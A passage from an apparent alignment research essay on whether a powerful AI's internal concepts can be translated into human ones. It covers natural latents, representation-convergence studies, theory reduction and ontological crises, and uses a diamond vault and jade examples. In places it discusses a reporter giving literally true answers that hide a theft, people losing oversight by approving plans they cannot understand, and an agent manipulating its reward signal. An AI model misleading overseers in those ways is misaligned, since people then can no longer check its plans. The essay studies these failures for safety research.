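This follows from splitting the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ given $M$ into the part that $X_1$ would remove and the part that would remain. The remaining part is at most $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$. The removed part is at most the information $X_1$ gives about $X_2$ and $\Lambda$ together, given $M$, which is at most $I(X_1;X_2\mid M)+H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$. If the mediation error is $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and each redundancy error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, the total is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$.

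Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely in advance. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. Let $\Lambda$ be whether the first batch contains mostly heads. The first batch determines $\Lambda$ exactly, and the second leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$. A simpler formula, which counts the larger error twice, gives a bound of 0.12 bits.

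Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Suppose $X_1$ is a fair coin flip and $X_2$ agrees with it 90% of the time. Only a constant can be computed exactly both from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, and conditioning on a constant doesn't make them independent. If Alice uses $X_1$ as her latent and Bob uses $X_2$, knowing Bob's latent still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, nearly half of the original 1 bit.

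In the vault example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the recordings from two cameras. If either recording alone is enough to tell whether the diamond is there, and the AI's state accounts for everything the recordings have in common, then the state determines whether the diamond is there. The theorem requires mediation only from the AI's state, so the human concept can leave out other things the recordings share, such as the lighting.

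But a thief who puts a screen in front of one camera breaks the redundancy. If this is rare, the error is small on average, but so is the information we want. If the diamond goes missing in 1% of runs, our total uncertainty about whether it is there is only 0.08 bits. An error of 0.08 bits is therefore compatible with an AI whose state contains no information about the diamond.

The assumption that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations may also fail, since people want an AI partly to predict things that they can't. The theorem also shows that a function from the AI's latent to the human one exists, but not that the function is short or that anyone could find it.

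Wentworth and Lorell also study *stochastic* natural latents, which replace redundancy with a weaker condition. Conditioning on any one of the three variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $\Lambda$ must make the other two independent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains that stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in data and could then be used to compute deterministic ones. This requires a proof that an approximate deterministic natural latent exists whenever an approximate stochastic one does. The forum version of *Natural Latents* says the first proof, from 2025, had a fatal flaw. A new proof followed on August 11, 2026.

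### Do human concepts qualify?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that many different minds in the same world would arrive at roughly the same concepts, including most human ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth attributes most of the disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger from AI to this hypothesis. Wentworth expects that it basically holds, so most human concepts have faithful and fairly short translations into a powerful AI's internal terms. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to be alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10–20%.

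If Yudkowsky is right, the translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the AI. In that case, even an AI that tried to follow instructions couldn't represent what they meant. Wentworth says a 99% chance of disaster would be a reasonable estimate in such a world.

Yudkowsky's reply to the post is less sweeping than this summary. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern possible actions, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. He considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

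One commenter answered that an AI that has to predict people will need to represent what they value, whether or not it shares those values. Natural latents make this point more precise. Suppose a proof is hard for people to understand. We could discover this from the exam results of either of two large groups of students, so the proof's difficulty is close to redundant. An AI that fully explained why the two groups' results were related would have to represent that difficulty. I think this is a good reply for AI systems that learn from human writing, but it gives no reason to expect the same of an AI that learns only from, say, physics experiments.

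Yudkowsky also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning could reliably aim an AI at a chosen concept, even if a translation existed. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and so doubts that more of the disagreement is about this question.

The most relevant experiments from 2026 measure whether different networks have similar hidden states, which is a weaker test than checking for natural latents. They concern the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as the idea that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from images. Wentworth and Lorell cite the hypothesis's original 2024 paper as evidence that concepts converge.

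Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) explains that larger networks and reporting only the best-matching pair of layers both inflate the scores. After a correction for this, several measures based on distances between hidden states no longer rose with network size. But larger networks still agreed more about which examples are nearest neighbors.

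You and colleagues then tested whether this agreement is only local. For each model, they linked all the examples into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then compared which pairs were linked. Agreement on these links also survived the correction and generally rose with the models' capability. It weakened when they required the lengths of the links to match too. Their strictest settings require very close matches, since even at the middle setting a 1% difference in length reduces a link's score to 0.37. The agreement about neighbors and links is more relevant to translation, which has to preserve relations but not distances. Still, two models can agree on which pictures are neighbors without either having a condition that stands for "diamond".

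*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a reason for more caution. Language models with random weights had more similar hidden states (0.864 on a standard measure) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity may come from their shared design. Among trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the models converge on how they perceive their inputs but not how they reason about them. If that is right, it fits Yudkowsky's expectation that concepts for describing the world will match better than concepts for acting in it.

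All these networks also learned from text and images that people made, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds trained on different data. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position. Learning systems may arrive at the same concepts under similar pressures and in similar environments, much as sharks and dolphins came to look alike despite having very different ancestors, but those concepts could diverge if the systems' design or training changed. On this view, researchers would have to check a translation again for each new kind of AI, even if it had worked for every earlier one.

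## Human concepts that are too coarse or false

Every capable network may have a counterpart to a human concept even if people are wrong about the concept or miss an important distinction. If a network has learned that a human theorem is false, a correct translation of the theorem is a false sentence, so the translation isn't a relative interpretation. A network that had learned more about diamonds than people know could therefore fail the test for the concept of a diamond. If the human concept is only too coarse, the network can pass the test, but the translation can still mislead.

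### Jade and moonshine

Suppose the vault holds a lump of jade instead of a diamond, and the year is 1763. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but nobody will discover this for another century. The lump is jadeite, which is the mineral people need. A plan for the vault would chemically turn it into nephrite, and the predictor predicts this. When people ask the reporter whether the jade will still be there, the answer is "yes".

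The answer is true. The right translation of the word, as people used it in 1763, is

$$\mathrm{Jade}^\tau(x):\quad \mathrm{Jadeite}(x)\vee\mathrm{Nephrite}(x)$$

and the lump satisfies this condition before and after the change. Asking more questions may not help. If the change leaves the translation of every word in people's language as it was, then by Tarski's rules every sentence of that language keeps its truth value.

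A coarse theory easily becomes false. Jadeite is denser than nephrite, so if someone also believed that all jade has the same density, their theory would contain a theorem whose translation is false.

One proposal is for the reporter to warn people when an answer leaves out such a detail. It would evaluate each possible answer under all the ways people might refine their concepts, perhaps weighted by how likely people are to adopt each one. If the results nearly agree, it answers as usual. If they vary a lot, it gives the best answer in people's present vocabulary and adds that the answer leaves out something beyond their current understanding.

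For example, suppose people would restrict "jade" to jadeite with probability $p$ and to nephrite otherwise. After the plan, "there is jade in the vault" is false under the first refinement and true under the second. If we count true as 1 and false as 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is one half, this is 0.25, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no question, and the reporter gives a warning. "There is a stone in the vault" is true either way, so its variance is 0. But if people had only a 1% chance of adopting the refinement that mattered, the variance would be about 0.01 and the reporter might not give a warning.

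The warnings would also become more common as the AI learned more, and they would appear where it knew more than human experts. People could then give up oversight by approving plans they didn't understand, or they could allow only plans they understood, in which case the AI might do no better than a team of experts. The reporter would also have to judge which details are relevant, since almost every ordinary word leaves some out.

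A reporter that refines people's concepts itself and answers in the improved language can mislead them. Suppose the vault holds a bottle of moonshine, in an era when people call both moonshine and water "water", and a robber swaps it for a bottle of H₂O. A reporter that has refined "water" to mean H₂O says that the bottle of water is still there. This is true in the reporter's language, but people hear it in their own and conclude that nothing has happened to their bottle. Here the refined meaning hides the theft, unlike in the jade example, where the coarse meaning hid the change.

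### Bridge laws

Scientists face a similar problem when a new theory replaces or explains an old one. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed that an old theory *reduces* to a new one if its laws follow logically from the new theory together with *bridge laws*. Bridge laws connect the old theory's special terms with terms of the new one.

Anderson, in *The Reduction of Theories*, sets out Nagel's main example. In thermodynamics, a gas with pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ obeys $PV=kT$, where $k$ is a constant for a given amount of gas. Statistical mechanics treats the gas as a crowd of moving molecules. It has no term for temperature, but it gives

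$$PV=\tfrac23E$$

where $E$ is the molecules' kinetic energy. If we add the bridge law $kT=\tfrac23E$, the gas law $PV=kT$ follows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains that we can treat the bridge laws in a reduction as definitions, and that the new theory with these definitions added then proves everything in the old theory. Such a reduction is therefore a relative interpretation in which the domain stays the same and shared words such as "pressure" keep their meaning. Logicians also allow translations that change the meaning of shared words.

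Unlike a logician's translation, a bridge law may also need evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel distinguished bridge laws that hold because of what the words mean, those that scientists adopt by convention, and those that state facts. The bridge law linking temperature to the energy of molecules doesn't follow from what "temperature" means in thermodynamics. It is a convention if scientists can measure that energy only through temperature, and a testable hypothesis if they can measure it independently, as Anderson notes they can. A researcher who matches "diamond" with a condition on hidden states should want the match to be a testable hypothesis too.

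Temperature, like jade, covers different things at the level below. A gas of molecules has a temperature, and so does radiation, which contains no molecules. Some philosophers think this prevents a reduction, because no single property of the parts corresponds to temperature. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends Nagel's account against objections of this kind. This poses no logical difficulty as long as a formula can list the cases, as the formula for jade does.

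### Deriving a corrected theory

Nagel's account has more trouble with old theories that are false. Galileo's law says that a body falling near the ground has a constant acceleration $g$. In Newton's theory, the acceleration at height $h$ is

$$a(h)=g\Big(\frac{R}{R+h}\Big)^2$$

where $R$ is the radius of the Earth, about 6,371 km. It is 0.003% lower at 100 meters and 0.3% lower at 10 km. Newton's theory therefore proves that Galileo's law is false, and a bridge law can't help, because both theories already use the same words.

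Kenneth Schaffner amended Nagel's account in 1967 so that the new theory only has to yield a *corrected* version of the old one. The corrected theory must predict more accurately than the original in almost all cases, and it must show why the original failed and why it worked as well as it did. It must also bear a "strong analogy" to the original, for example by giving nearly the same numbers. Newton's formula meets these conditions for falling bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that "strong analogy" is too vague to define reduction.

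Thermodynamics needs this amendment as well. Myrvold (2024) explains in *On the Relation of the Laws of Thermodynamics to Statistical Mechanics* that if heat is the motion of molecules, the laws of thermodynamics can't be strictly true. A gas's pressure, volume and temperature leave almost everything about its molecules open, and no practical way of preparing the gas excludes arrangements that will break the laws. From statistical mechanics, we can derive only weaker laws, which make the outcomes required by thermodynamics probable rather than certain.

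For large systems the difference is tiny. When a simple gas of $N$ molecules exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature, the typical variation in its energy, as a fraction of the average, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3N}}$$

This is a third for six molecules and less than one part in 100 billion for $10^{22}$ molecules, roughly the number in half a liter of air.

The correction affects the concept of temperature as well as the laws. According to thermodynamics, if no net heat flows between A and B when they touch, and none between B and C, then none flows between A and C. This law lets us sort states into groups with the same temperature, which requires "has the same temperature as" to be an equivalence relation. Statistical mechanics doesn't prove that it is. Myrvold points out that where the law noticeably fails, there is no such quantity as temperature, and repeated measurements give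 a spread of values instead of one. Other human concepts can also depend on laws that are only roughly true.

### Keeping the old theory exactly

Suppose we looked for an interpretation of the old theory without correcting it. *Comparing Classical and Relativistic Kinematics in First-Order Logic* (Lefever and Székely, 2017) gives axioms for special relativity and for late nineteenth-century physicists' theory of motion. The older theory includes the ether, a medium for light that is at rest for some observers and moving for others.

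Lefever and Székely's "Comparing Classical and Relativistic Kinematics in First-Order Logic" proves that classical kinematics interprets special relativity, but that special relativity doesn't interpret classical kinematics. So if the human theory were classical kinematics, a network that had learned special relativity would fail a test that required its theory to interpret the human one.

The proof uses symmetry. Special relativity has a model that contains only light signals and non-accelerating observers, in which some symmetry takes any observer to any other and any light signal to any other. An interpretation would turn this into a model of the older theory with the same bodies and symmetries. If we count two bodies as the same kind when a symmetry takes one to the other, that model would have at most two kinds. But in the older theory, no symmetry can take an observer to one moving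 at a different speed relative to the ether, and there are infinitely many such speeds, so there must be infinitely many kinds.

These translations don't use parameters. If we allow one, special relativity does interpret the older theory, including the false claim that some observers are specially at rest. Lefever and Székely also prove that the theories become definitionally equivalent once we add to relativity a predicate for observers at rest in the ether. We can define this predicate by picking any observer as the parameter and counting everyone at rest relative to that observer as at rest in the ether. Nothing in relativity supports picking one observer over another.

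Such translations preserve theorems by changing what the words mean. Lefever and Székely illustrate this with the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether. In relativity, two light signals leave an observer at right angles to each other, hit mirrors at the same moment and return together. In the older theory's version, the signals still return together, but they travel at different speeds and hit the mirrors at different times. The translation therefore doesn't preserve speed, distance or simultaneity.

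### Choices that physics leaves open

Correcting a theory requires choices, and some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis think this requirement undermines the hypothesis. Supporters often use the example of a gas, whose energy, volume and number of molecules summarize almost everything useful for predicting it. A 2026 critique argues that physics itself does not determine this summary, so a different mind could choose another.

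One part of the critique concerns entropy. Ludwig Boltzmann's definition counts the arrangements of molecules, $W$, that look the same on a large scale:

$$S=k_B\ln W$$

Here $k_B$ is a constant of nature. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so we have to divide the possibilities into small cells to get a finite count of arrangements. In classical physics we can choose the cell size, but the choice mostly doesn't matter. Splitting every cell into $m$ smaller ones raises every entropy by the same amount, $k_B\ln m$, so the entropy differences that thermodynamics uses stay the same.

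The choice of which large-scale properties to track matters more. The physicist Edwin Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can yet tell apart. If we mix equal amounts, a scientist who doesn't know the difference records no change in entropy. One who does know records an increase, and could have used the mixing to do work. The first scientist misses the change because "argon" covers both kinds, just as "jade" hid the change in the vault.

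Another point in the critique is that the laws governing molecules work equally well in reverse, so explaining why entropy grows also requires assuming that the universe began with very low entropy. This is weaker evidence for the critique because the assumption is a claim about the world, not a choice, and an AI in the same universe could discover it too.

A better example is the relation between Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity. Physicists rewrite Newton's theory in a geometric form that he never used so that they can derive it as a limit of general relativity. Whether the approximation is good then depends on which quantities we want to preserve.

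The critique shows that a detailed theory doesn't determine which coarse description to use, but someone's instruments and purposes may still give them reason to prefer one. An AI that had to predict the same measurements as people might well choose the same description.

### When a goal loses its terms

These choices matter in practice if an AI's goals depend on them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, uses the term *ontological crisis* for cases like the diamond-making agent, whose goal lost its meaning when the agent learned nuclear physics. We could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

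In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The method searches for a map $\phi$ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. As with an interpretation, states of the new model map to states of the old one. If $U$ is the old goal, written as a number for each old state, the new goal is $U\circ\phi$. The method also searches for a map in the other direction, $\phi^{-1}$, which need not be an exact inverse.

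Good maps should let each model simulate the other. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ describe the effect of action $x$ in the old and new models, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ describe what the agent sees in each state. If we translate a new state into an old one, apply the action and translate back, the result should be close to applying the action directly. The maps should therefore achieve

$$\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\approx T_1^x\qquad \phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1}\approx T_0^x\qquad A_0\phi\approx A_1\qquad A_1\phi^{-1}\approx A_0$$

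The method measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and adds them up. A computer starts with random maps and makes small changes that reduce the total. The best of ten runs gave this $\phi$:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
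| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave old cell 4 a value of 1 and every other cell 0. The new goal therefore gives new cell 5 a value of 1 and the rest 0, so the agent still heads for the right end.

Other goals translate less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 2, the new goal would give new cell 2 a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The right end translates better because the agent can see when it is there, whereas the inner cells all look alike.

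The map also misrepresents movement. One step right from the middle of the new corridor leads to new cell 4. If we translate the middle cell into the old model, take a step right and translate back, the agent is at the right end about half the time. Even without the step, the middle cell returns to itself only 27.6% of the time, so De Blanc's remark that translating to the old model and back nearly recovers the original state is true of the ends but not of the middle.

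De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large models. It doesn't handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths or an agent that gets new sensors. The search also found several local optima, so de Blanc repeated it. De Blanc hoped that studying how people reinterpret their own values would help.

The method can't recover a distinction that the old model lacked. If jadeite and nephrite both map to "jade", then $U\circ\phi$ gives them the same value, and an agent whose goal was to protect the jade would be indifferent to turning one into the other.

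### Which beliefs to give up

In the old corridor, it is a theorem that the right end is three steps from the left end, so "stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" are the same goal. In the new corridor, the theorem is false and the goals lead to different cells. De Blanc finds the right end more plausible but admits that the cell before it is a possible answer. The choice depends on which description the designer cared about.

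We could repair relative interpretation by requiring only some of the human theorems to survive. But we can't ask for as many as possible, because every theory has infinitely many theorems. Counting axioms doesn't work either, because "and" can join any finite number of them into one. *Distances between formal theories* (Friend, Khaled and colleagues, 2018) instead counts the concepts that separate two theories. Nineteenth-century and relativistic theories of motion then differ by only one concept, the ether. Yet removing the ether changes what "at the same time" means, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that the important beliefs survive.

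We could also require only that theorems be approximately true. The domain formula already allows some of this. In Newton's theory, we can prove that at altitudes below about 32 km, the acceleration of a falling body is within 1% of its value at the ground. This is an exact theorem about a limited domain, so it fits the original definition.

Small errors in an approximate translation can add up when we reason with it. If each of ten quantities is within 1% of the next, the first and last can differ by about 10%, so "roughly equal" isn't transitive and can't translate "equals". If 50 human axioms each fail in 1% of a network's states, a conclusion that depends on all of them could fail in half of the states. For an exact interpretation, checking the axioms is enough because every proof carries over. With approximate axioms, we have to check the important conclusions separately or keep track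 of how the errors add up.

The best repair is therefore Schaffner's, in which we correct the human theory, state where it applies, and ask whether the network theory interprets the corrected theory. The definition of interpretation stays the same, but someone has to choose the correction.

Sometimes the right correction is to give up a concept altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of demonic possession, which the idea of mental illness replaced. If we translated "possessed by a demon" as "has a certain illness", many old beliefs about possessed people could count as true. But if someone asks whether there is a demon in the patient, the answer should be "no".

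Researchers who test a network should therefore decide which theorems it must preserve before they look for a translation. If they drop each theorem that fails, every network will eventually pass. For the vault, they might require the network to preserve the theorem that a diamond can't be on the pedestal after a thief has carried it away, but not the theorems about how diamonds form.

When the concept is part of a goal, the people who have that goal should choose the correction, since different corrections can send the agent to different cells. But the guards of 1763 can't choose between jadeite and nephrite until someone explains the difference. If only the AI knows the difference, the guards must rely on its explanation to correct the concept they were using to check its plans.
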